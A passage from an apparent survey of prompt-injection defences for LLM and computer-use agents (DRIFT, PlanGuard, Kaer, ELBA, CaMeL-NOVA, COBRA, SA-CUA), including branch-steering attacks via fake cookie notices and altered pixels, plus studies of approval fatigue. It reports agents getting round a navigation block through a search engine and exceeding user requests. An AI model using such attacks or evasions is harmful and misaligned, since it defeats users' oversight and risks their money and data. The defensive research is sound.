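| Configuration | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Fixed plan | 43.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| Plan and validator | 58.5 | 45.8 | 5.4 |
| Plan, validator and isolator | 57.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but lowered utility by about 20 percentage points, and task success fell sharply on tasks of three or more steps. The validator recovered three quarters of the lost utility but more than doubled the attack success rate. The isolator brought that rate back down, so DRIFT's best result depends on a model that reads the attacker's text. The full system used about 2.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, well below CaMeL's token use in the same comparison.

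Attacks aimed at the isolator raised the success rate only to about 2%, although hand-written ones reached 7.6% in the banking tasks. Xiang and colleagues think a determined attacker may still mislead the validator. Approving reads automatically is also risky, because a request for a web page can carry private data in the address.

For Bob's invoice, DRIFT would send an unplanned second payment or a deletion to the validator. A substituted account number would probably pass, because it comes from Bob's email, and that is all the checklist can require of it.

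*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) is stricter about tools. Its planner produces a set of allowed actions. PlanGuard approves any call that exactly matches one of them and blocks any call to a tool that is not in the set. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a model compares the call with the user's request, the allowed actions and the agent's stated reasoning.

The researchers tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that its own caution would not affect the results. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the model reduced these rates to about 1% and 3%.

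The zero is weak evidence about replanning. PlanGuard blocks any tool its planner did not foresee, so it could not complete the coding task, for example, if the fix required one. InjecAgent's tasks are also single-step, and the user's tools differ from the attacker's, which suits a rule that blocks unlisted tools.

Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard cannot verify the payment details when a user asks the agent to pay a bill in an email. The plan includes a payment, but the planner never receives the correct account number. The model that reviews the arguments cannot supply the number either, and it also reads the agent's reasoning, which may already reflect the attacker's instructions.

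### Replanning from a fixed list of failures

Kaer lets the planner revise its plan without reading any free text. Kaer is designed for teams of agents, any of which may be malicious. When an agent fails at its step, it selects a reason from a fixed list. The planner sees a template for that reason, which names the problem and suggests permitted repairs. The planner can then change only the remaining steps, using a fixed set of operations, and the system checks the new plan against the original policies before continuing.

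The list limits how much an attacker can influence the planner. If it contained 16 reasons, each choice would carry at most four bits of information. That is enough to favour one repair over another but far too little to describe a new task or specify an account number. An attacker could send more by causing repeated failures. *Trident* (2026) addresses this by budgeting how much the planner may learn from untrusted data over the whole task.

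Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on their own benchmark of tasks that need replanning. They compared it with Magentic-One, which has no defence, and ControlValve, which can switch agents only as its initial policy allows. The table gives percentages for two OpenAI models.

| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Tasks completed without attack, Sol | Tasks completed without attack, Terra |
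|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0 | 47.8 | – | – |
| ControlValve | 69.8 | 80.4 | 54.3 | 34.3 |
| Kaer | 92.3 | 88.0 | 64.3 | 65.7 |

Most of the successful attacks on Kaer used the agents' ordinary outputs, which Kaer does not check by default. If an agent claims to have succeeded, for instance, Kaer does not replan. Kaer would also have trouble with the retired billing address. Its planner could detect that the call had failed and assign the step to another agent, but it could not read the new address.

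For Bob's invoice, Kaer would stop a malicious mail agent from getting the planner to include an extra payment step. It would not stop the payment agent from sending money to the wrong account, because Kaer's threat model excludes misuse of tools an agent is allowed to use.

### Language-based agent control

A system can limit what any plan can do instead of judging why a plan has changed. Zhou and colleagues call their version of this language-based agent control. In their system, ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types describe both the data a program handles and the effects it may have, such as writing to a file. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks the rules.

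One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves an entry accepts only values of a "trusted" type, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create those values. A program that tries to save an entry the model made up therefore fails the check. In 100 test tasks, ELBA produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

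ELBA can replan because a program may call the model again after reading a result. The model then writes another program, which must obey the same or stricter rules. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that obtains the model's code, checks its type and runs it. This produces an ordinary program with the same behaviour, so the existing guarantee applies whatever code the model writes.

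A payment tool in ELBA could accept only account numbers from the user's list of payees. The agent could then read Bob's email and change its plan as often as it needed to, but no program that passed the check could pay an account number copied from the email. Such a program could still pay the wrong person on the list, or pay too much, unless the types also restricted those choices.

On the Slack tasks, ELBA's policies instead check labels while the program runs, using the low-water mark and sealed results described earlier. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks ELBA and CaMeL each completed when there were no attacks.

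| Model | CaMeL, no policy | ELBA, no policy | CaMeL, with policy | ELBA, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 14 | 4 | 8 |

ELBA's advantage appears mainly when policies are on. Some of it may come from differences between the policies, since each system used its own. Even with this advantage, ELBA completed fewer than half of the tasks, no matter which model it used. It also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it calls the model again to respond to what it has read.

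## Branching plans in agents that operate a computer

The plans described so far call tools with fixed meanings, such as one that sends money. A computer-use agent instead looks at a screenshot, then clicks and types. It can use almost any website or application this way, but a click at a given point might open a message, delete it or confirm a payment, depending on what the screen shows at that moment.

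A planner that must finish before the system reads the screen has no way to determine whether a browser is already open, where the payment button is or whether a cookie notice will cover it. It has to write a branch for each possibility and leave the choice until the plan runs. Advertisers, sellers and people who send email control part of what appears on the screen, so untrusted content influences which branch runs.

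### CaMeL-NOVA

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. In its system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes the whole branching plan in a single call. A quarantined vision model then supplies the information the plan needs, such as a description of the page or the coordinates of a button.

NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". First, the vision model describes the screen. A function called `verify_hypothesis` then has a quarantined language model compare the description with a statement the planner wrote in advance, and that model may answer only OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Ordinary code uses the answer to select a branch, and only then does the agent click or type. Part of a plan for Bob's invoice might look like this, in simplified form:

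```
screen = summarize_screenshot("Describe the open page")
check = verify_hypothesis(screen, "The bank's payment form is open")
if check == "OK":
    field = find("the account number field")
    click(field)
    type_text(account)
else:
    open_payment_form()
```

Plans like this get long. The table compares CaMeL's average plan on AgentDojo with CaMeL-NOVA's on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

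| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branch conditions that depend only on values inside the plan | 79.4% | 9.4% |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run. The last row of the table matters most for security. Most branches on AgentDojo depend on values such as loop counters, which an attacker cannot influence, whereas nine in ten of CaMeL-NOVA's branches depend on data that a tool returned during the run.

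The extra branches let the agent complete many more tasks. Of 60 tasks that an undefended agent had completed, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 within three attempts, compared with 11 for a version of CaMeL without `verify_hypothesis` or the NOVA instructions.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this figure allows for repeated attempts. An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks on its only attempt. CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of those within five attempts, and only 31 (28%) on the first. The gap was smaller with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model. CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 of 339 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 60 for the undefended agent. First attempts are the fairer measure for consequential actions, because a retry doesn't reverse a payment to the wrong person.

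### Branch steering

In a branch-steering attack, the attacker changes what the agent perceives so that a harmful branch the planner has already approved looks like the right one, without adding any steps to the plan.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with cookie notices, which almost every browsing plan has a branch to dismiss. They put a fake notice inside an advertisement. When the agent used the vision model to find the notice, the model returned the advertisement's position, and the agent's click opened the attacker's website without departing from the plan. The plan repeats the same query on each new page with no information about which page is open, so an attacker can also route the agent through an intermediate site if the first site rejects suspicious links.

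A second attack used altered pixels instead of readable text. The researchers modified a banner on a drug information site until UI-TARS, asked to find a database of natural products, chose a link to one particular drug. UI-TARS also gave a plausible reason for the choice.

Foerster and colleagues tried using other models to check the vision model's answers. A version that checked them against the page's underlying structure caught 6 of 10 fake notices in simple advertisements. A version that also checked the screenshot caught 5 of 10 in more sophisticated ones. The first version wrongly stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second stopped 3. Neither version caught the altered pixels.

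*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes attacks that change a page after the agent checks it but before the agent acts, so even a correct check can go out of date. For example, an overlay may appear where the agent is about to click, or a price may rise after the agent has compared it with the user's budget.

Stealing money is harder than redirecting a browser. Foerster and colleagues think it requires a plan that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in at the right moment, and at least two consistent deceptions, such as one about the recipient field and another about the confirm button. The plan to pay Bob's invoice meets the first condition. An attack on it may also need fewer deceptions than they suggest, because the agent takes the account number from a document the attacker can write.

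Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice only if it matches an order. The plan has one branch that pays and another that reports a mismatch. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to report a match, the agent pays the invoice while still following its plan exactly.

### Following the plan is not enough

Branch steering violates data-flow integrity, the rule that outcomes must stay within what the user authorised. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that an attacker can also violate this rule when the agent takes the right branch, by changing an argument.

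The difference can be written in terms of runs, where a run is a sequence of actions with their arguments. Let T be the set of runs the plan can produce, given everything the screen might show. Let A(w) be the set of runs the user would authorise if w is the true state of the world. Control-flow integrity guarantees that the agent's run is in T, while data-flow integrity requires it to be in A(w). The first implies the second only if

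T ⊆ A(w),

which means that the user would accept every branch of the plan, with every value it could carry. Most useful branching plans fail this condition, because planners add branches for actions that are right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Paying Bob is authorised if the invoice matches the order and unauthorised if it doesn't, but both runs are in T.

Software security researchers reached the same conclusion two decades ago. Control-flow integrity originally meant stopping an attacker from making a program jump to code outside its intended paths. In 2005, Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* that attackers could compromise real web, file-transfer and remote-login servers without altering those paths, for example by overwriting a variable that records whether a user has logged in. The following year, *Securing software by enforcing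 data-flow integrity* proposed a defence against such attacks.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines data-flow integrity more narrowly, as concerning only where the values in a tool call came from. A separate property, judgment integrity, requires that a decision not change when an attacker alters parts of the data that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a reassuring note on Bob's invoice should not affect the agent's decision about whether the invoice matches the order. This is a sensible goal but hard to enforce, because no simple program can determine which parts of an invoice are irrelevant.

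### STEER-Bench

In October 2026, Zingrillo and colleagues published STEER-Bench, a branch-steering benchmark with 101 tasks in 9 domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and medical doses. They ran 74 of its attack configurations against two existing designs. Attacks succeeded in 67 cases (90.5%) against a ReAct agent and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA. Attacks that changed only the value in a field, and not the action or its destination, succeeded 96% of the time against both.

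In this test, CaMeL-NOVA lacked CaMeL's policies on arguments, which Foerster and colleagues had left out because such policies need tools with clear meanings. The result therefore shows how little a fixed plan does against these attacks without further checks, and does not measure everything CaMeL can do.

Eight of the nine attacks meant to introduce an action outside the plan succeeded, although CaMeL-NOVA's design should make this impossible. The benchmark scores the harmful outcome, so these attacks may have reached it through steps already in the plan.

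### Working out what a click does

A policy on payments works only if the monitor can tell which clicks make payments. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, point out that a rule about screen coordinates is meaningless because the button at those coordinates changes with the page and the screen size. Rules about browser actions are also easy to get around. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to a website, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

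One solution is for web agents to call named operations, such as searching a shop's catalogue, from a program written in advance instead of clicking. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. They manually classified the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. If every site offered a complete set of trusted operations, an agent could plan all 860 beforehand, and 81% could run without a model reading any data. Real interfaces are much less complete. The one built into WebArena's discussion forum supported only 33% of the forum's tasks.

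The same group then built such an agent, called Baya, and wrote the missing operations for four sites by hand. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. A ReAct agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, a benchmark of instructions injected into websites, no injection influenced Baya's actions, while 16.2% and 25.5% influenced the two ReAct agents. Few of those injections achieved the attacker's final goal. Baya took nearly four times as long per task as the ReAct agent with the same operations.

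Named operations prevent the agent from pressing the wrong button by mistake, but they do not protect the values or the choice of branch. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that alter the outcome within the planned program, which would include a changed account number on Bob's invoice.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) keeps an ordinary clicking agent and hides the untrusted parts of each page from it. The website's owner marks those parts, and the agent sees numbered placeholders in place of text that only a quarantined model can read. Chow and colleagues found that this approach completed 75.3% of WebArena's GitLab tasks, compared with 92.9% for Baya.

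ceLLMate lets the agent click freely and checks what the click causes. When a click changes something on a website, the browser sends an HTTP request to the site's server, and that request usually identifies the operation. Adding a login key on GitLab, for example, sends a request to an address used for that purpose. ceLLMate intercepts each request and checks it against a policy. To interpret the requests it uses an agent sitemap, a file in which the site's developers list each request and what it does.

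Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate neutralises branch steering, but it does so only when the policy forbids the resulting request. ceLLMate does not track which data led to a request or which branch of a plan the agent is in. If the policy allows payments to a certain account, the payment goes through even when the agent should have taken the branch that reports a mismatch.

### COBRA

COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues introduced alongside STEER-Bench, combines a branching plan with checks on requests. It gives each branch its own limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. It also covers calls to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

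1. The user approves descriptions of the websites and tools that the agent may use. COBRA stores a hash of each description, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it, and asks for approval again when the hash no longer matches.
2. The planner writes a branching plan from the user's request and the approved descriptions. If a critical value is missing, COBRA asks the user for it.
3. Ordinary code extracts the plan's branches and the variables they depend on. The planner then specifies which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may put in each field.
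4. As the plan runs, the vision model must return each observation in a set format, such as a number or a date, or report that it cannot see the information. Ordinary code evaluates the condition and activates the limits for the chosen branch. Limits from any enclosing branches still apply, and a branch's permissions expire when it ends.
5. Two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and outside services, check every web request and MCP call against the active limits. They block anything that does not fit.

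For Bob's invoice, the paying branch could permit only a transfer at the user's bank, to an account number the user had supplied, for no more than £500. The reporting branch would permit no transfers. An attacker who made the invoice appear to match the order could still trigger a payment, but only to Bob and within that limit.

COBRA can insert values read during the run into a branch's limits, so the protection a limit gives depends largely on where its value comes from. If the limit on the amount were "the total shown on the invoice", the proxy would check only that the agent paid the total it had read, which an attacker could have written.

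### How well COBRA works

None of STEER-Bench's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. When Zingrillo and colleagues repeated each case with the targeted component switched off, 174 succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of its benign utility. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless cases, all because limits from nested branches combined badly.

The proxies enforce the limits reliably, but the planner that writes them is a language model and sometimes gets them wrong, despite the perfect score. For 30 cases, the researchers wrote down the correct limits before running COBRA, then compared them with the planner's limits, which worked in 28 cases. The planner's limits blocked an authorised operation in one of the remaining cases and allowed an unauthorised one in the other.

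COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks on four benchmarks from other groups.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked | Attacks not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm (desktop tasks) | 51 | 51 | None |
| WASP (websites) | 21 | 19 | Two that depended on the meaning of text in a permitted request |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 1,223 | 1,210 | Thirteen in which a server secretly misused a legitimate call |
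| MCPSecBench (attacks on MCP) | 17 | 9 | Eight outside COBRA's threat model, such as bugs in the server |

The total is weak evidence about branch steering, because 94% of the blocked attacks came from MCPTox, where the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. CaMeL-NOVA also stopped all 51 attacks on OS-Harm.

On WASP, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks with sitemaps but only five without them. Without a sitemap, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so it stopped the five attacks that sent the agent to another site but not the 14 that misused a permitted site. In one of those 14, the user had asked for a comment on GitLab, and the attack tried to add an access key there instead.

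COBRA still makes a capable agent less useful. With Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and vision model, it completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks within five attempts, while a ReAct agent using the same model completed 51.0%. COBRA did better than ReAct when GPT-5 planned for UI-TARS, completing 36.8% compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone, but there COBRA had the help of a much stronger model. These tests restricted only which sites the agent could contact, so they don't measure how much usefulness would be lost by also limiting operations and values.

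Better plans recover some of the loss. The researchers had GPT-5 write five plans for each task and merge them into one plan with more fallbacks. This raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 and did not require showing the planner the screen.

### What COBRA does not check

COBRA does not verify that a branch condition is true. If the vision model wrongly classifies Bob's invoice as matching the order, COBRA applies the limits for the payment branch. A mistaken payment is then tolerable only if those limits are tight enough.

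Some important values never appear in a request. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of a checkout request that lists the items but not their total price. The proxy cannot use that request to enforce a budget, and the vision model may confuse the real total with a similar-looking figure in an advertisement.

COBRA also does not count repeated operations. Suppose the agent plans to pay Bob through the bank's MCP tool and to use the bank's website if the tool fails. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay him again through the website. Both payments satisfy the limits. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback can repeat an action but do not test how often this happens. A bank could prevent it by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting duplicates.

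The proxies do not intercept effects that occur outside web requests and MCP calls. A desktop email program may send messages through its own protocol, and a word processor can overwrite a file without contacting any server. The fixed plan still prevents the agent from adding such steps, but if the plan includes one, COBRA cannot check the values it uses.

Websites rarely publish agent sitemaps, and some owners may prefer not to because they earn money by showing advertisements to human visitors. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that explores a site and drafts a sitemap. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks, but people still have to review and update them. If the user's bank has no sitemap, COBRA cannot distinguish a payment to Bob from a payment to an attacker, because both requests go to the same bank.

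## Endorsement: letting untrusted data influence a trusted step

In every design so far, paying Bob's invoice requires an account number and an amount from an email that an attacker may have written. The payment can go ahead only if someone decides that it may use them. Security researchers call this endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Once a program endorses anything, noninterference no longer holds, so the protection depends on how the program makes that decision.

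### Certified procedures

Businesses routinely take orders and invoices from strangers and enter them in their books. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) draws on commercial practice to argue that a lattice of levels cannot express what a business means by integrity. A business protects its ledger by controlling which programs may change it and which people may run those programs, and an integrity level attached to the ledger records neither of these controls.

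The Clark–Wilson model separates data the business vouches for, such as account balances, from data it does not, such as what a clerk has just typed in. Only certified procedures may change the balances. A procedure that accepts outside input must convert every possible input into valid data or reject it, and a person must certify that it does. Biba's strict integrity policy would forbid such a procedure, while his ring policy would allow it without requiring anyone to check it.

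Clark and Wilson also wanted separation of duty, which divides a transaction among several people so that none of them can commit fraud alone. In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, and the payment may go ahead only if the earlier steps were done properly. Someone who controlled every step could order and pay for goods from a company that doesn't exist.

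A language model cannot be a certified procedure, because nobody can establish what it will do with every possible email. A procedure that contains a model might still qualify if it limits the model to a few harmless answers, or if ordinary code or the user checks each answer before the agent acts on it.

Separation of duty is harder for agents than it looks. Using one model to read Bob's invoice and another to approve it achieves little if both read the email, since the same text may fool both. Preventing the agent that makes the payment from editing the user's list of payees would help more.

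### Narrow answers

FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. Costa and colleagues make this type part of the answer's label. The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

where bool is a yes-or-no answer, enum is a choice from a fixed list and string is free text. A yes-or-no answer about Bob's email has the label (U, bool), while a summary of it has the label (U, string). A policy can then accept the answer in a consequential action and reject the summary.

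When the task is to add a meeting request to the calendar, the quarantined model returns only a Boolean to the planner, indicating whether the emails contain a request. If they do, the planner has the model extract the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents. Costa and colleagues reason that a Boolean alone is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

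The attacker's influence through such answers has a simple upper bound. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can make it give any of the k permitted answers, which amounts to log₂ k bits. For n questions with k₁, …, kₙ possible answers, the total is at most

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ.

If the planner can observe that a question failed, failure counts as one more possible answer. Here are the figures for some questions about Bob's invoice.

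| Question for the quarantined model | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email contain an invoice? | 2 | 1 |
| Does it match the order: yes, no or unknown? | 3 | 1.6 |
| Which of the user's 20 payees sent it? | 20 | 4.3 |
| What is the amount, up to £500.00? | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| What is the eight-digit account number? | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |

The last row shows that a type can exclude free text and still be too permissive. A system that accepts any whole number from the quarantined model will also accept an attacker's account number.

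Many small answers can also combine to give an attacker a lot of influence. For example, 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify an eight-digit account number. A planner has no good reason to request an account number this way, but it might ask one yes-or-no question about each of the 200 emails in a mailbox. An attacker who wrote all of those emails would have up to 200 bits of influence.

FIDES's labels do not track this accumulation. Joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged (bool joined with bool is still bool), so a policy that accepts one Boolean will accept any number of them. FIDES would need a separate counter, such as Trident's budget for what the planner may learn during a task. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the planner they ran on AgentDojo, where most tasks did not need them, so their results don't settle how well typed answers work.

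### What one bit can do

Garby and colleagues give an example in which a narrow answer is safe. An agent acknowledges incoming emails and puts a category in the subject line of each reply. The quarantined model chooses the category, and the monitor would normally block the reply because the choice depends on an untrusted email. The program therefore maps the answer to one of a small set of known categories before endorsing it. At most, an attacker can get an email acknowledged under the wrong category.

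A yes-or-no answer is more dangerous when the agent pays Bob's invoice only if it matches the order, because a false yes releases £480. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* makes this objection to earlier designs, arguing that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent into a harmful branch. Costa and colleagues are probably right that a Boolean has no room for an injected instruction, but an attacker who controls its value can still choose which branch the agent takes.

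The number of bits measures how many outcomes the attacker can choose between, not how much harm the worst one would do. If the agent can pay only Bob's saved account and at most £500, letting the email set the amount gives the attacker 15.6 bits but risks no more than £500. A yes-or-no answer that decides whether to transfer the user's savings carries only one bit but could cost far more. A policy for narrow answers should therefore depend on both their type and the action they influence.

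### Checking a value in ordinary code

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* gives the example of an agent that finds the name of a software package in a forum post. If the agent asks a second model whether this is the right package, an attacker can choose a name that contains an argument that it is.

Robust endorsement avoids this by requiring that a value have no influence on the standard it must meet or on the procedure that checks it. The researchers built this into SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer. It works in three steps:

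1. A component that has never seen the value works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. The expectation may be a single value, a short list or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code compares the value with the expectation, after removing differences in formatting. No model takes part in the comparison.
3. If they match, the system relabels the value as trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise, the value stays untrusted.

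An attacker can make the check fail, but can only pass it with a value that meets the expectation. If E is the set of values that would pass, the attacker's influence is at most log₂(|E| + 1) bits, counting failure as one more outcome. When only one value is acceptable, the limit is one bit, and the attacker can decide only whether the agent gets to use that value.

For Bob's invoice, the expected account number should be the one saved under Bob's name. Checking only that the number appears somewhere on the user's list of payees is weaker, because an attacker who writes the invoice can then send the money to any payee on the list, including an account the attacker persuaded the user to add last year.

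Code, rather than a model, can also check whether the invoice matches the order. The quarantined model would extract the order number, amount and account number, and code would compare each with the user's own records. An attacker could still make the model return false values, but the payment would go through only if all three matched what the user had already accepted. The code should also mark the order as paid, or Bob could get paid twice by resending the invoice.

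Each value needs its own check. SA-CUA's tests include fake invoices from an address that closely resembles a real supplier's, and some have the correct invoice number. An agent that checked only the number would accept those. The agent also has to compare the sender's exact address with a trusted document that lists the invoices the user expects and who should send them.

These invoices belong to a set of 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value that the agent needs. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against SA-CUA. SA-CUA completed 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 60.3% for the undefended agent, which sometimes failed because it had used the attacker's value. The researchers also ran ten of the harder tasks from several sets on two Claude models with standard safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but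 Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a confidential sales report to an impostor with a lookalike address. Checking for an exact match in the user's contact book would have caught both errors.

The tests suit this method because the researchers ensured that a trusted source could always supply the correct value. Ordinary tasks often lack such a source. On 99 harmless web tasks from another benchmark, SA-CUA completed 49.5%, compared with 91.9% for the undefended agent, partly because many tasks required acting on information that no other source could confirm. If a user wants to buy a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that it does. A first invoice from a new supplier has the same problem.

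The trusted sources may not be trustworthy either. SA-CUA treats GitHub, a site where anyone can publish code, as an authority on software packages, because the agent could not complete some tasks otherwise.

### Non-malleable endorsement

A check in ordinary code can still fail if the attacker influences how the agent uses it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) sets out conditions that prevent this. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning. For an agent, the main condition is that an attacker cannot decide when an endorsement happens or which value it applies to.

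Suppose the agent endorses an account number without checking it whenever the quarantined model classifies the account as one the user has paid before. Bob's invoice can then control when endorsement happens, because a hidden instruction in it can make the model classify any account that way. The planner should include the check in its plan before any model reads the invoice, and the check should run every time.

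If an invoice contained two account numbers, code might check one while the payment used the other, so an attacker could choose which account was paid. To prevent this, the system should relabel the exact value it checked as trusted and pass that value to the payment tool, without asking the model for it again.

Cecchetti and colleagues add a condition they call transparent endorsement: a program may not endorse information that its provider could not have seen. They illustrate it with a sealed-bid auction in which one bidder cannot read the other's bid but can submit a bid defined as one unit more. If the auctioneer endorses that bid, the bidder always wins at the lowest possible price. Under transparent endorsement, the auctioneer would have to reject it because it depends on a number hidden from the bidder.

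The same trick works on an invoice. Suppose Bob bills the user £480, and the user has set a private limit of £500 for payments to him. If the planner includes the limit with the invoice when it prompts the quarantined model for the amount owed, a hidden instruction in the invoice could make the model return the limit instead. Code would approve the £500 because it is within the limit, and Bob would be overpaid by £20 without having known the limit. The planner can prevent this by leaving the limit out of the prompt and letting code apply it afterwards.

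Even a sound endorsement gives outsiders some influence, so it helps to know exactly where. The formal model in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) gives every endorsement in a program its own identifier and records the endorsed value each time the endorsement is used. The analysis can then exclude the influence that the programmer accepted and look for any that remains. If an agent kept a similar log, an investigator could find every point at which an email had affected a payment.

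### Asking the user

When no trusted record exists, the agent can ask the user. The protection this gives depends on what the user has to decide.

| What the user decides | Example for Bob's invoice | What the attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent may use a tool | "Allow payments" | The account, the amount and the number of payments |
| Whether to allow one exact call | "Pay £480 to account 12345678?" | The account and the amount, if the user does not notice a false one |
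| A missing value, before the plan is fixed | "What is Bob's account number?" | Only the values that the user did not supply |

Approving a tool is the weakest of these, because it endorses every later call without showing the user any of them. The permission may also be much broader than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any other command.

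Approving an exact call is more precise. RTBAS asks for this approval only when a call would break its label policy. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user tells an agent to look up a recipe and buy any special ingredients. The web page has to influence the shopping list, so RTBAS shows the user the purchase for approval. A person can easily judge whether coconut belongs on that list. For a payment to Bob, however, few people could tell whether 12345678 is his account number, so the request should also state whether the user has paid that account before.

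### How carefully people approve

Frequent permission requests cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's 2026 figures. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless.

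Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue. The automated check relies on a classifier, which an attacker may be able to mislead. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

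*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides further, less direct evidence for this. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

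*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall. However, the agents may have improved, and reviewing finished code is a different task from approving a payment.

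Asking users for approval less often does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately. Another group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

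The standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. These figures do not measure resistance to prompt injection, because Yan's agent exceeded its task without any attacker and some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

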